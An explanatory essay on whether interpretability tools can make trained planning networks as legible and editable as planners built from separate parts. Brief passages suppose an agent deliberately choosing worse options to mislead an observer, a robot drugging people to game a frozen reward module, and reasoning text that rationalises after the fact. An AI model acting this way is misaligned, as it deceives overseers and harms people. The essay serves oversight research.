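# Can reading a network's internal plans replace building planners from separate parts?

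## Two ways to get a planner that people can read and change

In artificial intelligence, a planner is the part of a system that chooses actions based on what they will lead to. Examples include the route finder in a car and the part of a chess program that looks several moves ahead. Planning requires a goal, a way to compare courses of action, and a world model, which represents the state of the environment and how actions change it.

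Engineers can build a modular planner, whose goal, world model and search are separate components with defined inputs and outputs. They can also train an end-to-end planner, a single neural network that maps inputs to actions. Any planning inside this network is learned, and nobody has labelled the parts that do it.

The choice matters to whoever oversees the system. A planner is legible if a person can find out its goals, predictions and plans, and editable if a person can change one of these and the rest of the system adjusts as expected. Building a planner from separate parts provides a good deal of both by design. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, tries to recover these properties after training, and how far it can do so is an open question.

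### A planner made of parts

Take a grid of 5 by 5 cells.

```
row 5   .  .  .  .  G
row 4   .  .  #  .  .
row 3   .  S  #  .  .
row 2   .  .  #  .  .
row 1   .  .  .  .  .
```

An agent starts at S and has to reach G. The three # cells are walls. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall or off the edge leaves it where it was. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of world and defines it formally as a set of cells, four actions, and a transition function that gives the next cell for each cell and action.

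A modular planner for this grid needs only a goal, a world model and a search. The goal is a single entry, column 5 and row 5. The world model is a table of 88 entries, which give the result of each of the 4 moves from each of the 22 open cells. The search is breadth-first. It visits every cell one move from the start, then every cell two moves away, and so on, recording the previous cell on the path to each one. Here it visits three cells at distance one, four at distance two, four at distance three and two at distance four, then finds the goal at distance five. It then traces the recorded cells back to the start and returns a route: up, up, right, right, right.

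If someone changes only the goal entry, to column 5, row 1, the search returns down, down, right, right, right. This route shares only the starting cell with the previous one. Edits to the world model also change the route. If someone moves the goal back to the top corner and blocks the gap at the top of column 3, two of the 88 entries in the world model change (the moves into that cell from the left and right), and the search returns a nine-move detour through the bottom gap. A person can also read the whole route before the agent moves.

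### A network that walks the same grid

Suppose instead that a network takes 75 numbers as input, which record whether each cell holds a wall, the agent or the goal. Several layers of arithmetic turn these numbers into four scores, one per move, and the agent makes the move with the highest score. The numbers that the network computes at a layer for a given input are that layer's activations. Training starts from random weights, gives a reward whenever the agent reaches the goal, and adjusts the weights so that moves which led to reward become more likely. Nobody supplies a table of moves or a search procedure. After enough training, the agent takes the same five steps as before.

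A person can move the marked goal cell in the network's input, but we can't be certain from the mark what the network aims for. If the goal was in the top right corner of every training grid, a network that heads for the mark and one that heads for that corner would have earned the same reward, even though only the first will follow the mark when it moves.

The model and the route are no easier to locate. This wall layout allows only 22 × 21 = 462 pairs of agent cell and goal cell, so a network could memorise a good move for each pair without having any plan. Another network might compute every cell's distance from the goal and step to the nearest neighbour, and a third might run something like breadth-first search across its layers. All three would behave alike on these grids. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use tic-tac-toe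 to make the point. They argue that a lookup table could predict every next board perfectly, but that it would be unhelpful to call the table a model of the game. In systems with an explicit world model, they write, the designers determine where the model is, so its location is no mystery.

Testing the agent on altered grids helps, but only to a limited extent. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, cross grids written out as text. One variant contained a key but no door. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, yet it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. These counts can't distinguish a second goal of collecting keys from a habit left over from text in which keys usually matter.

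### How researchers look inside

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the methods for answering such questions from a network's internals. Five of them come up repeatedly.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from activations. For the grid, a researcher would run the network on a few thousand layouts, store the activations *h* of one layer, label each case with a fact such as the cell the agent will occupy three moves later, and fit a linear formula, *Wh + b*, to predict the label. Success on fresh layouts shows only that the information is present at that layer in a form that a simple formula can extract. Even this result needs baselines, because a probe for the goal cell would succeed trivially when the goal is already in the input, and a probe for the next move can do the same because the output contains it. Li and colleagues therefore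 reserve the words "learned" and "emergent" for world models that an equally simple formula could not extract from the input or the output. Researchers also fit the probe to random labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one, to see how much of the success comes from the probe's own capacity. This problem is worse with flexible probes, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats an older warning that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses.

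Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a version in which the researcher overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observes the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple case. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. A third run processes the Colosseum sentence with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation was sufficient in that context to produce the behaviour. On the grid, the researcher would copy activations from a run with the goal at the top into a run with the goal at the bottom, and measure the score for "up" minus the score for "down". If the difference went from −4 to +3, the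 patched activations would carry information that decides between the two routes. An unchanged difference is harder to interpret, since the information may be elsewhere or in several copies. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input could lead to different conclusions, with tentative evidence that some corruptions push the model outside its normal range of operation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) accordingly offers auditors a ten-step checklist, which includes running baselines before any patching, repeating tests with other metrics, seeds and prompts, and searching for redundant components.

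Ablation tests what depends on an activation or component by removing it, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after the removal to performance before. If the agent reached the goal on 90 grids in 100 before the removal and reaches it on 30 after, the score is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. This justifies the claim that the behaviour depends on the component, provided that removing random components of the same size does much less damage. It does not show what the component computes. Setting a component to zero may also give later layers a value they never received in training, and some of the damage then comes from that unfamiliar value. A backup pathway can also hide a real dependence.

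Steering adds a direction to the activations to push behaviour one way. A common method takes the average activation over grids with the goal at the bottom, subtracts the average over grids with the goal at the top, and adds a multiple of the difference while the network runs. Li and colleagues describe a well-known related experiment on a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The network had a single neuron that tracked sentiment. When researchers fixed it at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. A positive steering result is evidence of causal influence but not an explanation, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the push may alter several features at once or work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

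Transcoders can provide something closer to a wiring diagram. A transcoder is a substitute for part of a network, trained to give the same output through a few readable features, where a feature is a direction or unit that responds to one recognisable thing, such as "wall to the right". Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for one prompt, showing which features influenced each other and the output. The strength of each link is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by how much its output, carried through the layers in between, raises or lowers the later feature. Researchers have to prune or group the graph's many nodes before anyone can read it. A clean graph supports a detailed hypothesis about one input, but it may cover only part of the mechanism because the substitute only approximates the original. Researchers therefore need to test the hypothesis by intervening on the original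 network.

Using these tools, researchers have reported look-ahead, meaning internal use of information about future moves or states, in networks that play chess or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and in language models that write rhyming verse. Later sections cover all three cases.

### Five tests

If a researcher applies all these methods to the grid network and claims to have located the goal, the map and the route, that claim should pass five tests before anyone relies on it instead of building a planner from separate parts.

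1. Researchers can locate the goal, the world model and the plan.
2. What they have located drives behaviour.
3. Nothing else of importance also drives it.
4. Editing it has the intended effect and no other.
5. The reading still holds on new inputs and after further training.

The breadth-first planner's design almost guarantees that it passes the tests. For the trained network, each test requires separate evidence, and it is easy to mistake a result on one test for a result on another.

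Locating a world model inside a network does not show that the model covers what actions do, or that the network uses it. Li and colleagues' criteria cover only representations of the current state and leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet all of them with a map of the walls and still contain nothing that corresponds to the 88-entry table. And a network may not use information that a probe can find. Li and colleagues imagine a layer in which one half holds a perfect world model, but the rest of the network uses only the other half. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports this kind of dissociation between value and choice in language-model agents. Researchers therefore also need to show that what they locate drives behaviour, which they can check with patching, ablation and steering.

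I think that, for any oversight use, people most want to show that the goal they found is the only thing driving behaviour, and that a single positive experiment supports this claim less than any other. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete when its value alone determines the network's output. They think this may be achievable for small synthetic tasks such as modular addition but is unlikely ever to happen for ChatGPT. The sentiment neuron, for example, is not causally complete, because it controls the tone but doesn't determine the next character. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit, the set of components that researchers credit with a behaviour, usually explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour. On the grid, the rest might come from a habit of drifting right near walls, or from whatever takes over when the goal is somewhere unusual.

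Steering can seem to change an agent's goal when it has only made one action more likely. Suppose a researcher adds a steering direction and an agent that was heading for the top corner goes down instead. The goal may have moved to the bottom right, or the researcher may only have raised the score for "down". Starting the agent in the bottom left corner can distinguish these cases: with a new goal it should walk right along the bottom row, but with only a higher score for "down" it should keep bumping against the edge. Side effects also need to be measured. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. For example, an edit that shifts the route score by 6 and the wall-avoidance score by 2 has a specificity of 0.75. Changing the goal entry in the modular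 planner does not affect wall avoidance.

A reading of a network's plans may not hold for other inputs or after further training. Li and colleagues allow for "local" world models, which explain behaviour only on some inputs, and suspect that general-purpose systems will allow nothing better. Barez and colleagues note that the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, so an explanation validated at one checkpoint (a saved stage of training) may fail at the next. In the modular planner, by contrast, the goal entry stays in the same place when an engineer replaces the search.

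### Degrees of legibility in both designs

The difference in readability between the modular planner and the network is one of degree. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells needs a table of up to four million entries, which a person can check one at a time but cannot take in as a whole. If the engineers replace the table with a trained network that predicts the next state, they still know where the world model is, but they again need probes to find out what it contains. The modular planner can also become harder to edit. For example, an engineer might speed up the search by storing each cell's distance to the top right corner. If someone later changes the goal entry but forgets to update the stored distances, the planner will search in the wrong direction first and may choose a bad route.

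Trained networks also vary in how readable they are. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a spectrum and describe training methods that move a network along it. One method forces most of the weights to zero, which leaves much smaller circuits to read but causes some loss of performance. Keeping the circuits this readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. They also propose a measure that would suit either design. People who have been given an explanation predict what the system will do on cases they haven't seen, and the score is their accuracy minus that of people who had no explanation, so a printout of four million table entries might score poorly.

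## Arguments about designed and discovered meaning

An engineer writing a planner decides what each part is for and names it before the program runs, while a researcher studying a trained network has to find a part before proposing a name for it. Much of the dispute between the two approaches is about how far to trust these names, and doubts about designed names are older than deep learning.

### What a name guarantees

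AI programmers of the 1970s liked to give their code names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called these "wishful mnemonics", because a programmer who names a loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. His remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether the programmer could still argue that it implemented any part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that AI researchers still use such language. One of her examples is a remark by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, that the goal of the Go program AlphaGo was to beat the best human players and not just mimic them.

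The goal entry in the grid planner passes McDermott's test. It still decides where the agent goes when renamed G0034, and anyone can confirm this by changing its value. But suppose an engineer typed the target cell directly into the search code during testing and forgot to remove it. The variable GOAL would still hold column 5, row 5, and the agent would still arrive there. Nothing would look wrong until somebody changed GOAL and the agent went to the old corner anyway. So even a hand-written part needs testing, although here the test takes a minute.

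The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) turns this doubt into a general claim about interpretability in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He starts from a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The words make the diagram look readable, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same mathematics could model his sleep, with season, room temperature and exercise as the causes and the next day's productivity as the result. Replacing the words with random strings would make the model look much less readable without changing its content. Wentworth argues that interpretability consists in connecting the quantities inside a model to things outside it, and that we are no better able to check that a node called "tree" represents trees than to check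 what a neuron represents.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied under Wentworth's post that he agreed with the point but thought the title too strong. He argued that a probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to read than a network that does the same job with 5,000, but that people could read neither if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion. He expects probabilistic systems scaled up to general intelligence to contain billions of unlabelled nodes inferred from data, so today's small examples are weak evidence of how readable those systems would be.

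More also survives Wentworth's renaming test than he acknowledges. The search function in the grid planner receives only the goal entry and the table of moves. That restriction holds whatever the inputs are called, and anyone can verify it by reading the code. In an ordinary trained network, by contrast, later layers can draw on anything that earlier layers computed. A designer's names also often come with a record of where the numbers came from. If an engineer filled the table by driving a robot into every cell and noting where it ended up, somebody else can repeat the measurement.

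The philosopher Emily Sullivan reaches a related conclusion about science in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). She argues that the understanding scientists can get from a model is limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, not by the model's complexity or opacity. She is writing about scientists who use networks to study the world, and someone who oversees a planner also needs to know what the planner computes. But her point about evidence still applies to a node called "tree", which needs evidence connecting it to trees.

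### The case for building in the parts

The best-known argument for designed meaning comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She writes about models that score people, for instance for bail or loans. She argues that an explanation fitted to a black box afterwards is a second model, which must disagree with the first somewhere because otherwise it would be the same model. Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data whose variables already mean something, such as age or the number of previous offences.

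Rudin's argument about explanations applies directly to transcoders, which are fitted substitutes, but less to patching and ablation, which act on the network itself. A complete account of a network could also be easier to read than the network, just as source code is far easier for programmers to read than the compiled machine code that does the same thing. Her argument about accuracy is harder to extend to planners, because a camera image has no ready-made variable for "pedestrian about to step out". Engineers usually train a network to supply one, so the readable planner takes its input from an unreadable part.

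Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted unreadable parts and proposed to give each one a fixed job. Vendrov (2022), in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, summarises the architecture in LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A trained world model *f* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A cost module *C* turns a state into a single number, with lower numbers for better states. The actor searches for the actions *a*₁, *a*₂, … that minimise the total predicted cost,

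*C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … , where each *s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ).

A configurator adjusts all the other parts to the task.

Vendrov argues that this would make interpretability much easier, because people could check a plan for catastrophic states before the system carries it out. In the comments on the post, he adds that every action by an explicit planner has a clear causal reason, namely that the world model predicted a particular low-cost state. This is true of the grid planner, whose agent moves up because the search finds the goal in five moves that way. Starting with a bump into the wall would take six moves, and starting left or down would take seven. Anyone can test this explanation by blocking the gap at the top, which changes the first move to "down".

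In LeCun's design, the reason for an action would be harder to use because the predicted state is a list of numbers from a trained network. The reason may come out as "this list scores 0.31 and that one scores 0.42". Vendrov concedes that decoding the state could be hard, but expects it to be much easier than working out an agent's aims from the activations of a network that maps inputs to actions. That seems fair, since the researcher at least knows which numbers to decode and what they are supposed to represent. The advantage disappears if engineers train a fast policy network to imitate the results of the search, an option LeCun also describes, because the policy network then produces actions without a search that researchers could inspect for the reason.

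The design also makes some edits harder than they look in its diagram. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes passages in which LeCun requires that neither learning nor outside modification change the built-in part of the cost. People would have to redirect the agent through the configurator, which might only reweight a few built-in drives.

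### How joint training blurs the parts

All of this assumes that the world model contains only predictions and the cost module contains all the preferences. Joint training doesn't enforce this division. Suppose engineers give the grid planner a learned world model and a learned cost module, and train both together on a single score that rewards reaching the goal and heavily penalises crossing mud. They intend the world model to predict that the agent will enter the mud, and the cost module to assign mud a high cost. But training could equally produce a world model that predicts mud cells are walls and a cost module that ignores mud. The agent walks the same route in both cases, so both get the same score. In the second case, anyone who reads the world model will find walls that don't exist, and setting the cost of mud to zero won't change the agent's behaviour.

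Training on behaviour alone leaves open what the numbers passed between the world model and the cost module mean. For any reversible recoding *r* of states, the world model could output *r*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) instead of *f*(*s*, *a*), and the cost module could undo the recoding before scoring the state. Every one-step plan would then get the same score as before, because *C*(*r*⁻¹(*r*(*f*(*s*, *a*)))) = *C*(*f*(*s*, *a*)). Limited capacity adds to the problem, because a world model that can keep only some distinctions is most efficient when it keeps the ones that matter for the goals the system already has.

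The obvious remedy is to train the modules separately. If engineers train the world model only to predict recorded observations, predicting an imaginary wall counts as an error. LeCun's built-in cost also helps, because training can't move preferences into or out of it. But Vendrov questions how separate the modules would remain, and worries that end-to-end training could lead the world model or the configurator to learn implicit policies. According to the discussion under his post, LeCun draws the world model as differentiable with respect to the cost, and the configurator could hardly learn to adjust the other parts unless they adapted together for some period. In the same discussion, Byrnes was "moderately optimistic" that a world model could remain just a world model, because engineers can tailor its data structure and learning algorithm narrowly to that job.

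An experiment could settle this disagreement for a given system. If a world model contains only predictions, engineers should be able to swap in a different cost module and have the system pursue the new goal competently without retraining. The planner with imaginary walls would fail this test if the new goal lay across the mud.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar blurring in agents built around language models. The name comes from Descartes's division of mind and body, which the paper applies to the boundary between a trained model and the hand-written software around it. The software holds the agent's permissions, stopping rules, retry instructions and memory format. The model receives this information only as text or structured data, and acts only by writing text that the software can parse.

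The paper arranges agent designs by how much of this control lies outside the model. "Bounded services" are at one end, and they advise and check while people keep the authority to act. "Integrated agents" are at the other end, and they learn their own memory, stopping and recovery from the consequences of their actions. Tool-using language models are in between. According to the paper, moving control into the model should make an agent less dependent on details of the wrapper software and more robust in settings with rich feedback. It also makes the agent harder to constrain and audit, because outsiders can read fewer of the decisive variables.

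The paper treats the outside of the boundary as only partly legible too. Small changes to prompts or data formats can change what the model does, so engineers can't edit one side and assume the other will behave as before. The model's written reasoning, which passes through the same channel as its tool calls, may be a plausible explanation produced after the fact.

The paper also predicts that the boundary will weaken in use. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool calls, the model can learn its own conventions for choosing tools, stopping and recovering from errors, even though the wrapper still contains rules for these. Those rules then resemble the unread GOAL variable, except that the cause is training rather than an engineer's mistake. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* is a conceptual paper that supports this forecast with argument and has no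 experiments of its own. It leaves room for interpretability, since it says that the oversight penalty of integrated agents would shrink if people found audits that kept pace with the agents' autonomy.

### The case for finding the parts

Some researchers expect trained networks to develop parts of their own. Ruthenis (2022), in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, compares a network with an unknown program. A program assembled by random changes to machine code would be very hard to understand, and understanding one would hardly help with the next. A program in an unfamiliar language would also be hard at first, but anyone who worked out the language could then read every program written in it. Ruthenis argues that networks contain something like this kind of language.

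Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, compares specialised modules inside a network to a customer ordering sculptures from an artist. If the two number the possible sculptures and the customer sends "1", the artist has to take "1" to mean the same sculpture every time, or the arrangement fails. If there were very many possible sculptures, the messages would have to describe components, such as the number of figures and the expression on each face, and these descriptions would need stable meanings too. Ruthenis argues that modules should likewise settle on consistent formats for the information they exchange. Researchers who decoded a format could read every message in it, and could also edit messages with few side effects, because the channel exists to carry information between the two modules. He lists seven such interfaces, including one from the world model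 to the planner and one that carries the planner's own earlier thoughts. He also predicts that the whole world model will be a separate module made of consistently formatted concepts that people would recognise.

A programmer who had read the source code of InnoDB, the MySQL database's storage engine, for five years disagreed in the comments on Ruthenis's interfaces post. He pointed to a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in the inner loop of almost every query. After 20 years of optimisation, the function works well but has no clear internal boundaries, because the easiest local fix is usually to reuse whatever variable is at hand. He expects training to leave networks without clear internal boundaries too. Another commenter replied that the function is a small part of a more orderly program, that its comments divide it into five phases, and that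 each condition uses only a handful of the available variables.

The reply defends modularity in a loose sense, but it gives less support to Ruthenis's conclusion. Programmers wrote the comments that mark the five phases, and a network has no such comments. The commenter also admits that nobody has a good definition that would identify a program's natural parts from its structure.

The sculpture argument also has a gap, because a shared code doesn't have to stay fixed. The customer and artist could use one numbering on Mondays and another on Tuesdays, and as long as both knew the day, every order would be filled correctly. A researcher who worked out the format from Monday's messages would misread Tuesday's. Two parts of a network that receive the same input can likewise vary their code together based on that input. Planning may not even require a system to store a single best-guess model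 of the world. The system could instead sample many candidate models, weight each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjust its plan in the direction that would improve it under each one.

Ruthenis advocates discovering meaning in a trained network, but he expects the network's learned heuristics to each read the world model in their own way, with no shared format. He also suggests encouraging interfaces artificially, which is a form of design, and cites as an example an older paper that trained a world model separately and then a much simpler controller on top of it.

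If a network did contain a clean interface between its goal and its search, people could use it to change the network's goal. Another post by Wentworth, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), proposes to "retarget the search" in this way. He assumes that a capable system will contain a general search procedure that takes a target as input, and that it will also represent some concept people would be glad for it to pursue. Researchers would find both and make the concept the search's target. They would then have a modular planner without having to build one from separate parts.

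The proposal works only if the slot exists, and joint training may have spread goal information through the search instead. It also requires the right concept, and a large world model may contain several near-copies of "what the user wants" that agree in ordinary situations but differ when a search optimises for one of them. A forum post, *Trying to isolate objectives*, suggests looking for the slot by training a network on one reward until it knows its environment well, then training it on an unrelated reward in the same environment and seeing which weights change. The post calls it naive to expect these changes to correspond to the objective, and the grid shows one reason for caution. Retraining a network to go to the bottom left corner instead of the top right would change any goal entry it had, but it would also change a plain habit of going up.

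### Specifications and hypotheses

A designed name specifies what a part should do, so tests can show that the part is wrong, just as a builder has to move a wall that doesn't match the plan. A discovered name is a hypothesis about something nobody specified. When it doesn't fit the part, the name usually has to change, as a surveyor would correct a drawing that put a wall in the wrong place. The two kinds of name can look identical, as a plan and a drawing of the same house can.

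In the grid planner's table, the entry for moving right from column 2, row 3 should return the same cell, because a wall is in the way. If it returns column 3, the entry is wrong. Suppose a researcher finds a feature in the trained network that is active in the three cells immediately left of a wall, and calls it "wall to the right". But the feature is also active in the five cells of column 5, which border the edge of the grid, not a wall. The network may wrongly treat the edge as a wall, or the feature may mean "a move right will fail", in which case it is correct in all eight cells. No design document specifies what the feature means, so the researcher has to find out what later layers do with it. For example, they might only lower the score for "right", or they might also compute a detour, which would make sense for a wall but not for the edge.

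A designed name is trustworthy when it has a precise specification, the part meets that specification in the situations where people will use it, and the rest of the system cannot bypass the part. Many designed names fail the first condition. Byrnes sketches one way to build the social part of LeCun's cost module. People rate video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether a human is in pain. Engineers then train a network on the weighted ratings, freeze it and install it in the module. A robot that strapped people into beds on morphine and heroin drips, so that they praised it deliriously, might score highest on joy, company, interaction and praise, and lowest on pain. Because the planner searches for low-cost states, it tends to find exactly those that the frozen network misjudges. Engineers would know this module's location and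 name, but they could not say what it rewards in situations unlike those the raters saw.

The most persuasive evidence for a discovered name is a prediction, written down in advance, of where the feature should be active, where it should be inactive, and what will happen when someone changes it. The researcher also has to test rival names. "Wall to the right" and "a move right will fail" imply the same activity beside every wall, so testing more walls would not show which name is right.

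Once a researcher has turned a hypothesis into predictions like these, testing it looks much like testing a part against a specification. Researchers need probes to study a trained world model even inside a modular planner, so for the contents of learned parts, design and discovery differ in degree. How much they differ depends mostly on how much each side has written down and tested.

Boundaries between parts are different, provided that code enforces them. If the search function can read only the goal entry and the table of moves, no hidden goal elsewhere in the program can influence its choice of route, and a person can establish this without understanding any entry in the table. To say the same of a discovered goal, researchers would have to account for everything else in the network that affects the action, which is the hardest of the five tests. Finding more features that fit their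 names would not be enough. But researchers could retrain the network so that its later layers receive the goal only through the feature they found, which would make the feature's name a specification and the feature itself one of the separate parts, built by the researchers.

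## What can be proved about recovering a world model or an algorithm

Testing a discovered name takes experiments on the particular network, but a few general results show what such work could achieve. One theorem implies that any sufficiently capable agent encodes an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. Other results show that a great many incompatible readings of a network's internals can pass the accepted tests.

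### A world model recovered from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study environments with finitely many states, where the agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state, and can get from any state to any other. The probability *p* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. They define a world model as a table of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

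The agent receives its goal as an input. The simplest goals require some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. More complex goals chain these sub-goals into a sequence, and may let the agent choose between sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem's main assumption is bounded regret, which limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance any agent could have. If *δ* is 0.2 and the best possible chance is 50%, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture.

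It states that the agent's choices determine an estimate *p̂* of every transition probability, with

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

A two-room example shows how the procedure works. An agent can "go right" or "go left", and it stays put if the action points at a wall. The door sticks, so going right from the left room works only 70% of the time, while going left always works. An observer who doesn't know the 70% figure starts the agent in the right room and gives it a choice. It can begin with "go right" and then get from the left room to the right at most *k* times in ten attempts, or it can begin with "go left" and then do so more than *k* times in ten. The agent's first action shows which alternative it has chosen.

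| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | go left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | go left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | go right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | go right |

Without watching the door, the observer raises *k* one step at a time, sees a perfect agent switch at 7, and divides 7 by ten to get 0.7. The estimate is rough, since a door that worked 73% of the time would also give 0.7. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21 (one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt), for which the theorem limits the error to about 0.14. An agent with *δ* = 0.5 may settle for an alternative with half the better one's chance of success, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the limit rises to about 0.20. Deeper goals narrow the range of possible estimates. The observer fills in the rest of the table by repeating the questions for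 the other moves.

When an outcome is certain or impossible, the error limit is zero. All 88 entries in the grid planner's table describe such outcomes, so an observer could recover the table exactly from any agent that met the assumption.

The agent has to handle goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities if it is optimal only for the next state. For example, if both actions have the same chance of leading to the right room, either choice is optimal whether that chance is 10% or 90%.

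They tried a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. The procedure seems fairly robust, since it achieved these errors even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. But these agents already planned with an explicit model estimated from experience, so the experiment only tested whether the procedure can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't show how well the procedure would work on a network trained end to end.

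*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that *δ* is below one half. At one half, an agent could answer every question by tossing a coin, and its answers would reveal nothing. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the state, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the goals still refer to hidden states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has. If goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need the probabilities.

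Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. The ten-attempt question covers 1,024 sequences of success and failure, but a choice between two sequences is enough. In the two rooms, a perfect agent would choose three successes in a row (probability 0.343) over a single failure (0.3), but it would choose a single failure over four successes in a row (0.240). These two choices show that *p* is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

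### Missing locations and assumed goals

The procedure returns the same table for any two agents that make the same choices, even if one plans with a stored model and the other looks up the right first action in a huge list. Both would satisfy the theorem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is loose enough that people can view even a policy as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

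A network computes its choices from its activations, so the activations must contain the information, which is some encouragement to people looking for it. The theorem doesn't show which layer to look in or how to edit what they find. An observer who learned that the agent expects the door to work 70% of the time would still not know how to change that expectation to 30%.

The procedure also assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues infer a world model from an agent's choices and its goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers the goal from the choices and a world model. People are unsure what the grid network's goal is. If it heads for the top right corner whatever anyone asks, its choices reveal little about the walls. An agent that deliberately picked the worse alternative would mislead the observer. Both agents break the competence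 assumption, but an observer who sees only first actions might not notice. The grid network also can't accept questions of this form, because its only goal input is one marked cell.

### Many readings of one small network

Looking inside a network could settle whether it plans or looks up answers, provided that the tests rule out wrong interpretations. Tests don't always do this, even for a network that computes the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One hand-made network computes XOR with two hidden neurons. Neuron *h*₁ adds the inputs. Neuron *h*₂ doubles that sum, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

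| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If *h*₁ counts as on at 1 or above and *h*₂ at 3 or above, then *h*₁ computes OR, *h*₂ computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". If the thresholds are instead 2 for *h*₁ and 1 for *h*₂, then *h*₁ computes AND and *h*₂ computes OR. Both readings fit the activations on all four inputs, but patching can separate them. Copying *h*₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) changes the output to 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. If outputs above one half count as 1, this matches the first reading but not the second, under which the output should be 0.

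Patching doesn't always narrow down the possible explanations so well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to patching exactly as the algorithm's variables should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

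With only six hidden neurons, the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, so they are not 85 separate mechanisms. Still, a researcher who found just one of them would see a perfect score and might report that this was how the network computed XOR, even though the other 84 score just as well.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that language models may differ, but think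 anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

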